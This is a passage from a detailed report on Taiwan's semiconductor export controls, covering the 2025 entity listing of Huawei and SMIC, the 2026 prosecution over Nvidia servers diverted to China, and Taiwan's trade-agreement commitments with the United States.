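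The United States had listed Huawei six years earlier and SMIC four and a half years earlier, so a routine comparison of lists does not explain why Taiwan acted in June 2025. The clearest sign of a change in policy was that Taiwan had told BIS in public comments about a month before that it would extend its export controls on semiconductors and work more closely with Washington, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Taiwan Adds Huawei, SMIC, Hundreds More to Its Entity List*. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Trump administration had been urging Taipei to take a firmer line on chips for China. Taipei also had a reason to please Washington. As The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* (2025) points out, it was negotiating over the "reciprocal" tariffs that Trump had suspended for 90 days, and the suspension was about to end.

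The role of the Sophgo affair is less clear. Brady Wang of the market research firm Counterpoint Research told Liu the listing was not a direct response to the discovery of TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors. He called the discovery a "wake-up call" that led both TSMC and the government to look for gaps in their oversight. Galen Zeng of IDC, another market research firm, gave the affair more weight, saying American worries about indirect supply routes had pushed Taiwan to tighten its controls.

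### What exporters have to do

A company must get an SHTC permit from the International Trade Administration before exporting to Huawei or SMIC. Customs officers will not release the goods without one. According to 張's *邊境全面攔查！戰略性高科技貨品名單增列265項 無許可證一律不放行*, the agency applies the same rule to direct sales and transshipments.

The Diplomat lists printed circuit boards, special chemicals, sensor parts, optical lenses and even USB drives among the goods that may now need a permit. When the list consisted mostly of arms dealers and sanctioned organisations, few Taiwanese companies had any reason to deal with the names on it. Huawei and SMIC buy ordinary industrial goods in large quantities, so once they were listed, the same legal definition applied to a great deal of ordinary trade.

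The law allows these sales with a permit. When the ministry added 18 products to its control lists in February 2026, it explained that officials grant the permit once they are satisfied that a transaction carries no risk of weapons proliferation, according to 聯合新聞網's *經濟部：先進半導體設備等18項高科技產品納出口管制*. The ministry was talking about goods on the control lists, but the same permit applies to unlisted goods sold to listed buyers.

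That test is hard to apply to a buyer like Huawei. An official who looked only at the product would have to approve a USB drive for Huawei's accounts department, since it has nothing to do with missiles, but one who looked at the buyer might refuse everything because Huawei's chips can serve the Chinese military. American policy is simpler, because BIS generally reviews applications to supply companies on the US Entity List with a presumption of denial, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Taiwan's trade agency mentioned no such presumption when it confirmed the listing, which leaves its officials a lot of discretion.

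Outsiders can't easily judge how they have used it. When the agency updates the list, it publishes the number of names added and the new total, but not how many applications it has approved or refused. The updates therefore don't show whether SMIC has received supplies under permit, or whether the agency has fined anyone for selling to SMIC without one.

### Three hypothetical orders

#### Cleaning chemicals for SMIC

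Suppose a chemical company in Kaohsiung sells SMIC 200 drums of a solvent for cleaning wafers. The solvent is on no control list, contains nothing American, and is not a product of American technology that would bring it under an FDPR. Before June 2025, the company could ship it without a permit as long as the deal had none of the warning signs in Taiwan's catch-all. Now the solvent is an SHTC simply because SMIC is the buyer, so the company needs a permit, which officials can grant or refuse. If it ships without one, customs can stop the drums at the port, and the company risks a fine or the suspension of its trading rights, but not prison.

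The listing has its clearest effect on this kind of sale, because neither US rules nor Taiwan's covered it.

The requirement also applies when the buyer is unlisted but the ultimate user is on the entity list, according to The Diplomat. The company therefore can't avoid it by selling to a distributor in Shanghai that it knows will pass the drums to SMIC. But it can avoid the requirement if a subsidiary in China makes the solvent from Chinese ingredients, because nothing is then exported from Taiwan. Bloomberg noted that Taipei has no jurisdiction over the mainland subsidiaries of Taiwanese chipmakers, according to Mothership, and it would have none over a chemical company's subsidiary there either.

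The company could also send the recipe for the product instead of shipping the product itself. It is disputed whether the Foreign Trade Act covers technology, and a commentator told the Taipei Times in 2024 that Taiwan did not review technology exports.

#### Dies for a designer that works for Huawei

Suppose a design company in Xiamen that is on no export-control list orders 7-nanometre dies from a Taiwanese foundry. The company says the dies are for its own AI accelerator, but Huawei supplied the design and will receive the dies.

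If someone at the foundry knows that Huawei is the ultimate user of the chips, the foundry needs a permit, because Huawei is on the entity list. This requirement is new, since Huawei was not on the list in 2024.

If nobody at the foundry knows that the dies are for a listed company, the listing probably changes nothing. No entry on the control list covers the dies themselves, and the buyer is not on the entity list, so the foundry doesn't have to apply for a permit or file an end-use document unless the deal has a warning sign. A customs officer who checks the shipping papers finds a company in Xiamen or a packaging plant, and lets the dies through. Even if officials demanded an end-use assurance, the designer could write it. If Taiwan had listed Huawei a few years earlier, the Sophgo order would most likely still have gone ahead.

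Under the American rule of November 2026, the foundry would generally need a licence for this order because the designer is Chinese, whether or not the foundry knew about Huawei. In that rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also tells foreign foundries to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. That would help them detect a hidden Huawei subsidiary abroad, but not an independent foreign designer that Huawei pays.

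Taiwan's trade agency can add the Xiamen company to the entity list once it learns what happened. By then the foundry will have delivered the dies, and Huawei can look for another designer.

#### An AI server for an unlisted Chinese company

In the third case, a Taiwanese manufacturer sells a server with eight advanced Nvidia processors to a cloud computing company in Hangzhou. The buyer is a real business that is not on Taiwan's entity list, has no connection with Huawei and intends to use the server itself.

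The listing of Huawei and SMIC does not affect this sale. The manufacturer needs a Taiwanese permit only if the server fits an entry on the control list or the deal has a warning sign. The Straits Times reports that in October 2026 the economy minister was still planning to add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to the list. But the manufacturer would need a US licence, because US controls on advanced AI chips apply whether or not the buyer is on the US Entity List.

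Taiwan could have added the Hangzhou company to its list if it had reason to suspect it, but thousands of Chinese companies might want such a server. In 2025 American officials identified dozens of Chinese companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities but did not add them to the US Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). Taiwan would therefore have missed those resellers even if it had copied the American list exactly.

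### How much the listing changed

The experts Liu consulted called the listing largely symbolic because American restrictions were already in place. That is a fair description for TSMC, which was already following those restrictions. The Diplomat also says the listing did not radically expand what companies like TSMC had to do.

The Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News expected the listing to have little effect on suppliers, according to TrendForce's summary, *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025). The newspaper reported that most Taiwanese technology companies declined to comment, but noted that they had distanced themselves from Huawei or stopped shipping to it after the United States listed it. It thought that Taiwanese makers of phones and network equipment might gain from Huawei's troubles. Taiwanese investment in China had also been shrinking for years, from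 a peak of US$14.6 billion in 2010 to less than a quarter of that by 2024, according to Mothership.

These reports are limited evidence because they date from the days after the listing became public, when no company would have wanted to say it still sold to Huawei. They also cover Huawei much more than SMIC, which has different suppliers. Some of these, such as solvent makers, may never have had to think about American rules.

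Bloomberg expected a larger effect. According to a summary titled *Taiwan places export controls on Huawei and SMIC*, it wrote that the two companies would lose access to Taiwan's plant construction technology, materials and equipment, which could set back China's development of AI chips. *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech* (Nusca, 2025) also linked the listing to reports that Taiwanese companies had helped build plants for Huawei.

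Bloomberg's claim of lost access is more convincing for materials than for equipment or construction work. Taiwan already required permits for the main production machines, with prison as a possible penalty, so the listing adds little there beyond spare parts and less important equipment. Construction work often consists of labour and design, which Taiwan's export law barely covers, and contractors tend to carry it out through Chinese subsidiaries. The new requirement clearly covers materials made in Taiwan and shipped to SMIC. But "lose access" is too strong even for these, because officials may grant permits and SMIC may find other suppliers.

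Zeng thought that Huawei and SMIC might have to look for replacements in China, and that Chinese makers of equipment, materials and components would benefit in the long term. This is a serious objection to controls on simple goods. If SMIC switches to a Chinese solvent, the Taiwanese supplier loses a customer and a Chinese competitor gains experience supplying an advanced plant. The objection is weaker for materials that Chinese companies can't yet make pure enough, because SMIC would have to accept lower yields or buy from another country, such as Japan.

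The listing's effect is hard to measure. Taiwan's trade statistics sort exports by product and destination, so they do not show which chemicals went to SMIC and which to its neighbours. Chip production is not a much better measure. Epoch AI expected SMIC to make the dies for more than a million Ascend processors in 2026, so the listing evidently did not shut down its advanced lines. But that estimate does not show how many more dies SMIC might have made with easier access to Taiwanese supplies.

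The listing's political effect is clearer. Chiang told Liu that Washington had long wanted Taiwan to regulate sensitive exports on its own initiative rather than follow American rules. Before the listing, a failure to keep chips from Huawei was mainly a matter between TSMC and American regulators. The Diplomat argues that the Taiwanese government would now share the blame for such a failure, and doubts that smaller companies can vet their customers well enough when even TSMC could not.

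Taiwan's permit requirement also does not depend on American politics. If Washington relaxed its restrictions on Huawei as part of a deal with Beijing, Taiwanese companies would still need permits from Taipei unless Taiwan changed its own rules. Taiwanese exporters would probably press the government to do so.

### Reactions in Beijing and Washington

On 17 June, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry responded to the listing by accusing the United States of politicising trade and abusing export controls. He said the Taiwanese government's attempt to ingratiate itself with Washington would "only hurt and ruin Taiwan's interests", Mothership reported. China's embassy in Washington called relations between Taiwan and Chinese companies an internal affair and referred questions to Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, according to Export Compliance Daily.

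China later blacklisted eight Taiwanese defence contractors, which WorldECR describes as its response to the listing. It did not target the chip companies whose products Chinese manufacturers need. China could also have complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where Taiwan is a separate member. The Diplomat called this unlikely, partly because the WTO's dispute settlement system is weak and partly because a formal case would raise questions about Taiwan's status.

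Huawei and SMIC did not respond to reporters. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had said in an interview the week before that there was no need to worry about chips, because Huawei could make up for weaker ones by stacking them and linking them in clusters. He was talking about American restrictions, and his argument applies mainly to computing performance, not to a shortage of materials at a chip plant.

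In Washington, the House committee on competition with China welcomed the listing and called Taiwan a "critical partner in protecting our technology".

### The list since June 2025

The trade agency has continued to update the list every few months. The additions since September 2025 have been smaller than the June 2025 batch.

| Update | Names added | Names removed | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
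| June 2025 | 601 | Not given | 10,844 |
| September 2025 | 279 | Not given | Above 10,800 |
| December 2025 | 213 | Not given | Not given |
| June 2026 | 265 | 13 | Above 11,480 |
| October 2026 | 343 | 90 | Above 11,660 |

The figures for June 2026 come from the agency's press release, 中央社's *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體* (2026). The October figures come from 聯合新聞網's *管制戰略性高科技貨品出口 經濟部新增343個涉武擴活動實體*. The agency also issued an update in April 2026. The published changes do not add up to the published totals, possibly because the agency removed or merged some entries without announcing it. The October total was still current in November.

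In October the agency added 77 entities from Mexico, more than a fifth of the batch, and the United Kingdom had the most removals, according to NOWnews' *最新戰略性高科技出口管制名單 墨西哥一口氣增加逾70個實體*. The June 2026 additions came from Iran, Russia, Mexico, Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates. Most of these changes have little to do with semiconductors, so a longer list does not necessarily mean tighter controls on Chinese chipmakers.

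Taiwan's list can also repeat the omissions of other governments' lists, because officials rely mainly on them. The Straits Times reports that by June 2026 the United States had published no additions to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest pause in more than a decade. A committee of US agencies had approved more than a hundred additions in 2025, including the AI company DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, but the Trump administration held them back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS later listed Megaspeed, a company it suspected of diverting AI chips to China. Taiwan's ministry can legally list companies without waiting for Washington, and it kept adding names during the pause. But if it listed a large Chinese company before the United States did, it would have to justify the decision without an American precedent.

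Taiwan has also left out many companies that the United States listed. In August 2026 Wang Tsai-yi, a researcher at the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET), where Chiang is a fellow, published a comparison of the two lists. She found 1,490 entities on both at the end of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026). Taiwan had adopted 55.36 per cent of the names the United States added between 2018 and 2025, but 79.7 per cent of those added from 2023 onwards.

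The share for the earlier years must therefore be well below 55 per cent. How far below depends on how many names the United States added in each period. If half of them came before 2023, the calculation would be:

2 × 55.36 − 79.7 = about 31 per cent

Huawei and SMIC belonged to this older group until June 2025. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chipmaker that the United States listed in 2018, was still not on Taiwan's list. A Taiwanese company that sells to Jinhua therefore does not break the rules on listed buyers, although it still needs a permit for anything on the control lists.

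Wang recommended that Taiwan review the US listings from before 2022 and decide which to adopt, instead of copying them all. The two governments might reach different conclusions about Jinhua, for example. The US Commerce Department listed it partly to protect American memory makers, and in 2024 an American judge acquitted it of stealing trade secrets from one of them, Micron. But Jinhua had developed its memory chips with the Taiwanese foundry UMC, which pleaded guilty in the same case, so Taiwan has its own reasons to watch what its companies sell to Jinhua.

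## The 2026 prosecution over Nvidia servers sold to China

In May 2026 Taiwan's coast guard seized 56 AI servers that a Taiwanese dealer was trying to send to Japan. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung say the servers were ultimately going to China, and that 74 others from the same order had already arrived there. All 130 contained the B300, an advanced Nvidia processor that needs a US licence for sale to China. Accounts of the indictment identify the two Chinese buyers only as customers A and B, and do not suggest that either was on Taiwan's entity list.

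The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* describes the case as Taiwan's first known crackdown on the black market in AI chips. In August, prosecutors charged eight people over the exports, including an Nvidia manager. The charges were forgery and breach of trust, and none was an export offence. No court has ruled on the charges, and the account of the scheme comes almost entirely from the prosecutors.

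### From a drug case to the indictment

According to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*, the coast guard came across the servers while investigating drug smuggling. It found that a man named Yu, who ran a customs clearance firm, had apparently used false documents to declare AI servers for export. On 20 May investigators arrested Yu along with the head of a trading company called Long Wins and the president of Flying Tiger Technology, the dealer that had bought the servers. A court ordered all three detained.

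Investigators then looked into how Flying Tiger had obtained the servers, which came from Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 29 June they searched Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei, its distributor Albatron Technology, and the data-centre company Chief Telecom. *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026) reported the next day that investigators had questioned six people and sought detention for three of them. The three were two Super Micro sales managers and Albatron's general manager.

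SETN's *美超微案風暴擴大* (2026) reports that in late July investigators searched the home and office of Chang, a senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch. His detention brought the number in custody to seven, according to TVBS's *輝達晶片伺服器銷中案第3波搜索 輝達經理遭收押* (2026). The prosecutors filed the indictment on 24 August.

Reports differ on whether prosecutors indicted eight people or nine. Taipei Times gives both numbers, because eight people face charges over the exports and a ninth in a related matter. UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* gives the sentences prosecutors are seeking for the eight.

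| Defendant | Position | Sentence sought |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Senior partner manager, Nvidia's Taiwan branch | Five years |
| Lin | Senior sales manager, Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary | Five years |
| Wang | Senior sales manager, Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary | Five years |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins | Five years |
| Chen | President of Flying Tiger | Three years |
| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom | Three years |
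| Yu | Head of the customs clearance firm | Eighteen months |
| Lu | General manager of Albatron | A lenient sentence, because he confessed and cooperated |

The ninth defendant is Ho, who runs a small electronics company. Prosecutors say he issued four false invoices that helped Lin and Lu take about NT$39.16 million (US$1.2 million) from Albatron, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). All three face a separate charge under the Securities and Exchange Act. Flying Tiger's owner, another man named Chen, is a fugitive, and prosecutors have not indicted him. The Business Times writes that Chang and eight others allegedly organised the shipments, a total that is correct only if it includes the fugitive and excludes Ho.

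### Where the 130 servers went

According to prosecutors, the two Chens saw in February 2025 that they could profit from reselling AI servers. They and others, whom prosecutors have not identified, took control of a company in Japan that could serve as a transit point. The Chens found a first buyer that summer, and Super Micro later agreed to sell 130 servers to Flying Tiger in batches of 2, 64 and 64.

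The first buyer could not pay. UDN reports that Flying Tiger feared losing its status as an approved Nvidia customer if it failed to complete the purchase, so Lu introduced a buyer in China. Super Micro's Wang then discovered that servers from an order Lin had handled were going to Chinese customers. He allegedly hinted to Lin that he knew, and Lin gave him a share of the business to keep him quiet. Wang's friend at Long Wins supplied the second Chinese customer.

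The shipping dates come from UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*.

| Export in 2026 | Servers | Route | Chinese customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Directly to China | A |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia | B |
| Two shipments in February | 24 | Through Indonesia | A |
| Left Japan on 11 April | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | B |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | Declared for Japan | A, according to UDN |

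The first two batches contained 66 servers in total, and the third contained 64. UDN's reports all date the first February shipment to the 2nd, but they give either the 12th or the 24th for the second. Customer A received 40 servers in all, and customer B received 34.

If each server held eight B300s, the usual number, the Chinese customers received 592 processors. That is far fewer than the two million or more TSMC dies that reached Huawei, although a B300 is much more powerful than any processor Huawei could make from those dies.

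Reports of the profit differ mainly because of currency and rounding. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* (2026) gives the prosecutors' exact figure, US$21,205,531 after subtracting what the servers cost. Epoch Times' *涉走私英伟达芯片至中国 台湾8人遭起诉* (2026) puts it at more than NT$670 million, and 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, at more than NT$600 million. At about NT$31.6 to the dollar, all three are the same sum. It works out to a large margin on each server:

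$21,205,531 ÷ 74 = about $287,000

Prosecutors attribute this money to the two Chens and allege that the employees earned much less. Super Micro's two managers received bonuses of about US$63,000 and US$84,000. Lu expected NT$6 million from Albatron for the order but had received about NT$160,000.

### What stopped the last 56

When Yu tried to send the 56 servers to the company in Japan, customs officers noticed something suspicious and asked for an SHTC export permit, so Yu applied to the International Trade Administration. Prosecutors say he supported the application with false product information pieced together from Super Micro's website. The investigation became public before the agency had approved a permit, and the servers stayed in Taiwan.

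UDN does not explain why customs considered the servers SHTC when Taiwan's control lists had no entry for AI chips. The officers may have matched the servers to a broader entry for computers or seen one of the warning signs in the catch-all. UDN also mentions no such demand for the earlier 74 servers, although those were the same kind of machine and eight had gone to the same company in Japan. If the last 56 needed a permit, the earlier 74 probably did too.

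The border control therefore seems to have depended on whether an officer became suspicious. Once one did, asking for a permit was effective even though Taiwan had no criminal ban on the export, because the goods could not leave while the application was pending and Yu had to give officials documents they could compare with the manufacturer's. The coast guard's inquiry made the servers even less likely to leave, and the two investigations apparently focused on Yu at about the same time.

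### How the checks on the buyer failed

Nvidia and Super Micro required a customer for B300 servers to be on a list of buyers that Nvidia had approved, to state who would use the servers and for what, and to promise not to resell them. Both companies' Taiwanese and American offices then reviewed the order. If it was for eight or more servers, their staff also had to inspect the site where the customer would install them. Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger passed all of these checks.

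The prosecutors say only that Flying Tiger got onto Nvidia's approved list by "unidentified means". But its later claim that it needed 130 servers for its own use should have been questioned, because its business was buying and selling servers.

On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger's president signed the end-user statement. He declared that his company would use the servers, install them in Taiwan at Chief Telecom, and not export them to anyone under US sanctions. This was only the buyer's own assurance, which Taiwan's permit system can also accept.

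A check on Flying Tiger's money might have contradicted the statement. But Flying Tiger bought through Albatron, which paid in advance, rather than directly from Super Micro. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays a report in DIGITIMES, this arrangement kept Super Micro from checking the source of Flying Tiger's funds. Prosecutors say the payment originated with a Chinese company. A supplier that sells through a distributor therefore needs to know who is paying the distributor, especially if the distributor is lending the customer the purchase price.

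Two days after the statement, staff from both companies visited Chief Telecom. They saw a working data centre, but Flying Tiger had only a price quotation for the space, which it presented as a lease. The area could not hold 130 servers, and it lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them. A server with eight B300s draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so the order would have needed:

130 × 14 = 1,820 kilowatts, before cooling

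An inspector can check a demand of that size against the data centre's contract with the customer, ideally by asking someone other than the project manager trying to win the customer's business. Prosecutors allege that Tsai, the project manager at Chief Telecom, helped create the false impression.

Chang and Lin were also on the visit, with colleagues who allegedly knew nothing of the plan. Prosecutors say Chang knew the quotation was not a lease and that the space was too small, but said nothing. He then allegedly told Nvidia's executives that the inspection was complete and asked them to approve the order before the review had finished. If that is true, the executives based their decision on a summary from a colleague who wanted the sale to go through. Technical staff could have prevented this by sending their findings directly to the executives.

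The delivery in three batches offered another chance to discover the scheme. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Super Micro delivered the servers in January and March 2026. By March, all 66 servers from the first two batches had left Taiwan, so anyone who checked for them at Chief Telecom before releasing the last 64 would have found none. None of the accounts of the indictment mentions such a check.

A customer's lack of space for the servers does not prove bad intent, since a young company might reasonably wait for Nvidia to promise it servers before signing a lease. Asked about earlier cases of this kind, Nvidia argued that the United States should welcome young companies' plans to expand in friendly countries and not treat them as a warning sign, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. That is a fair reason to accept the order, but it does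 little to justify delivering all the servers before the customer has anywhere to put them.

### Why prosecutors charged forgery and breach of trust

Channel NewsAsia's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* reports that sending such chips to China is not a criminal offence in Taiwan, so prosecutors rely on other laws. Under the Foreign Trade Act, exporting servers to China without a licence could bring only administrative penalties, even if customers A and B had been on Taiwan's entity list.

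The administrative fines were also small compared with the profit. If the trade agency had treated the servers as SHTC and imposed the maximum fine of NT$3 million for each of the five shipments that reached China, the total would have been NT$15 million, or about 2 per cent of the NT$670 million that the two Chens allegedly made.

The Keelung prosecutors also could not charge anyone with breaking American export rules, which only American authorities enforce. In a separate case, the US Department of Justice accuses three men of conspiring to send China servers that were assembled in the United States (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). One of the three is a fugitive named Chang, who is not the Nvidia manager.

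Forgery was the simpler of the two charges available in Taiwan. The criminal code punishes fabricating documents in someone else's name and knowingly putting false information in certain business records. The false end-user statement and the doctored web pages are the clearest examples of false documents in the prosecutors' account.

Breach of trust is harder to fit to the facts. The offence applies to someone who manages another party's affairs, violates their duty to that party in order to gain illegally or cause harm, and damages the party's property or interests. The alleged victims are Nvidia and Super Micro, whose employees are accused of undermining the companies' sales controls. The other defendants owed the two companies no such duty, but a Taiwanese court can convict outsiders who commit the offence together with an insider.

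Prosecutors argue that the scheme damaged both companies' reputations and share prices. They also say the companies' exports became subject to mandatory inspection, which delayed deliveries and left them owing penalties to customers. But Super Micro was presumably paid for the 130 servers it sold. Much of the harm came from the discovery of the scheme, and the defence could argue that the sales themselves caused the companies no financial loss.

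The charges therefore depend on the deception. If a Taiwanese company had shipped its own B300 servers directly to an unlisted buyer in Shanghai, with accurate papers and its directors' approval, neither charge would have applied, even though the servers would have been just as useful to the buyer. The company would have betrayed no employer and forged no document, though it could still have faced prosecution in the United States and perhaps a fine in Taiwan.

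### The companies' response and the trial

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, arrived in Taipei a few days after the coast guard seized the servers. He said that Nvidia rigorously explained the rules to its partners and that Super Micro needed to strengthen its checks. Super Micro replied that its policies were in line with those of companies like Nvidia, and called for industry-wide solutions.

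Taiwan has not accused either company of wrongdoing. PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro placed four employees on leave during the investigation and, after the indictment, attributed the arrests of two former employees to its cooperation with the authorities. But Tom's Hardware notes that Taiwanese investigators, not Super Micro's own audit, uncovered the scheme. Albatron and Flying Tiger did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

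Nvidia defended its employee Chang more strongly as the case went on. In August it promised to work with the authorities on resolving the allegations. By November it had told Taiwanese political officials that it disagreed with the charges and thought he should not be under investigation, NDTV Profit reports. The officials replied that they had no role in the case. Nvidia also asked TSMC for advice, but TSMC declined to get involved. The prosecutors said they knew nothing of Nvidia's contacts with the government, according to 許.

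Nvidia says it investigated and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". This makes the breach-of-trust charge unusually difficult, because one of the alleged victims denies that its employee took part in the scheme. Prosecutors can proceed without Nvidia's support. The company also has an interest in Chang's acquittal, since a conviction would mean that its own manager was the "core figure" prosecutors describe in releasing the chips.

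Nvidia and the prosecutors could both be partly right. Chang might have known the data centre was too small and hurried the order through to make a sale, without knowing the servers would go to China. The prosecutors' claim that he hid the Chinese source of the money is therefore more damaging to him than their claim about the lease. Press accounts of the indictment mention bonuses for the two Super Micro managers and Lu, but no payment to Chang.

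At the first preparatory hearing in the Keelung District Court, in October, Chang said that the charges misunderstood his job. He argued that the company had procedures and that many decisions were not his alone, 許 reports. At the second, in mid-November, Tsai also denied the charges. He compared Chief Telecom to a landlord and said that customers in the industry often move their servers elsewhere, according to 許. Prosecutors accuse him of helping to fake a tenancy. The court was still holding preparatory hearings to establish which points the two sides disputed, and had not reached a verdict.

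## The move in 2026 from listing companies to controlling chips and servers

In February 2026, three months before the coast guard seized the servers bound for Japan, Taiwan promised the United States that it would bring criminal cases against companies that break export controls. The promise is in the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (ART). The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) signed it for the two governments because they have no diplomatic relations.

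### What Taiwan promised in the trade agreement

Most of the ART is about tariffs, food and cars, but Article 5.2 deals with export controls. Its first six paragraphs commit Taiwan to do the following.

1. Keep an effective control regime, align it with US controls in force, and make sure nobody "backfilled or undermined" those controls. A Taiwanese company backfills when it takes a sale that an American competitor has to refuse.
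2. Issue further rules to stop the diversion of advanced semiconductors, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing items to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
3. Align its rules with American ones, particularly the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for semiconductors.
4. Enforce the controls through both administrative and criminal cases.
5. Begin the legal reforms needed for a catch-all based on national security, and for controls on intangible technology.
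6. Consult Washington regularly, with a view to restricting Taiwanese dealings with parties on the US Entity List and the US Treasury's sanctions lists.

It is unclear what aligning with the FDPR would mean. The United States needs that rule because its law does not otherwise cover a die made in Hsinchu. For Taiwan, exporting that die is already a Taiwanese export, no matter whose machines made it. The commitment could mean that any shipment needing a US licence under the FDPR should also need a Taiwanese permit, or that Taiwan should write its own FDPR for goods made elsewhere with Taiwanese technology. The first reading fits better with *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026), which describes the ministry's aim as keeping Taiwan from becoming a loophole for transshipment.

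The fifth paragraph would change more of Taiwan's law. Taiwan's present catch-all is about weapons proliferation, so it is hard to apply to a cloud company in Hangzhou that wants AI processors to run a shopping site. A catch-all for national security would let officials object to that sale because the processors add to China's computing power. Controls on intangible technology would cover transfers that customs officers cannot inspect, such as an engineer emailing a production recipe to SMIC.

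Taiwan has left many names on the US list off its own, and the phrase "with a view to restricting" in the sixth paragraph does not oblige it to add them.

### What binds Taipei before the agreement takes effect

Taiwan's legislature has not approved the US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART). The agreement takes effect the day after the two sides notify each other in writing that they have completed their internal procedures. Taiwan's procedures include submitting the text to the legislature for review, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

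The government had still not submitted the ART to the legislature by 26 November 2026. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that day that the cabinet would send it over, together with a memorandum on investment, once the United States had settled its final tariff rates, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看*. The delay is about tariffs, not chips. The tariffs that the ART was supposed to lower lost their legal basis, and Washington is rebuilding them through investigations under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974. It has proposed 15 per cent for Taiwan, the same rate as in the ART, and will hold a hearing on 25 January 2027. Cheng expected the final report in January or February, according to 許. Approval after that is not assured, because President Lai Ching-te's party has no majority in the legislature.

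Article 5.2 is therefore not yet binding. It also has no deadlines, although other parts of the ART give Taiwan six months to accept American approvals of medical devices and three years to end recruitment fees for some migrant workers.

The pressure on Taipei comes from tariffs. Under Article 5.4, Washington will consider how well Taiwan has carried out the security commitments when deciding on tariff exceptions. Article 7.4 allows the United States to impose extra tariffs on national security grounds whether or not the agreement is in force. According to USTR, Taiwan's preferential treatment under any US semiconductor tariffs also takes into account its "economic and national security alignment". In *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅 學者示警：301稅率無上限*, 廖 (2026) quotes a scholar who warned that if the legislature rejected the agreement, the United States might raise tariffs under Section 301, which sets no maximum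 rate.

Taipei can also carry out much of Article 5.2 before the ART takes effect. The Foreign Trade Act already lets the economy ministry decide which goods to control, so it can add controls on chips without a change in the law. Lower tariffs on American cars, as Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin explained in November, need the ART to take effect and then a change in Taiwan's tariff law.

### The ministry's steps during 2026

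The ministry's additions to its control lists in February 2026 included high-end 3D printing, quantum computing and the process technology for gate-all-around transistors, according to 許. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides, which reduces leakage at very small sizes. TSMC introduced them with its 2-nanometre process. The United States had put controls on the same three technologies in September 2024, along with other governments that had agreed to do so.

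None of these additions would have affected the two diversions. Huawei's 910B die and Nvidia's B300 both use an older kind of transistor. The February entries protect knowledge of how to make the next generation of chips, but did not include a separate entry for finished AI processors.

In June the government was considering much stricter controls on AI chip sales to China, to give the authorities more legal tools against smuggling, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times. 許 reports that the plan covered chips above a certain level of computing power. The controls would therefore depend on a chip's capability, regardless of who in China bought it. The ministry responded on the evening of 9 June with a statement and its latest entity list.

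A week later Kung told legislators his ministry had begun work on the legal changes. He said it still had to consult the agencies responsible for national security, science policy and finance, according to 聯合新聞網. In July he promised a complete review of the restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China, but said any wider control affected industry's interests and needed agreement between ministries.

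Kung was more definite in his interview with Bloomberg on 12 October, saying that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge semiconductors to its controlled goods and that sending them to China would become a criminal offence under the Foreign Trade Act. The Straits Times reports that he also tied the plan to the ART, under which some Taiwanese controls would "correspond to American ones". He declined to give a date.

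To make exporting AI chips to mainland China a crime, the ministry must both put the chips on a control list and designate mainland China as a restricted area for them. The existing prison sentence under Article 27 would then apply. That sentence matches the five years in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

In a written report for the hearing on 2 November, the ministry said its planned measures were still under study. Officials said high-end chips and advanced computing products would come first, reportedly followed by machine tools, according to 許.

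### The proposed Articles 13-2 and 27-3

Legislators from the governing Democratic Progressive Party, including Chung Chia-pin, wanted to write the controls into the Foreign Trade Act itself. Their bill was a response to the Super Micro affair and to an inconsistency Chung had raised in June, that Taiwan blocks exports of chipmaking machines to China but allows exports of chips.

The proposed Article 13-2 would forbid anyone to export four groups of goods to mainland China without permission, according to 許:

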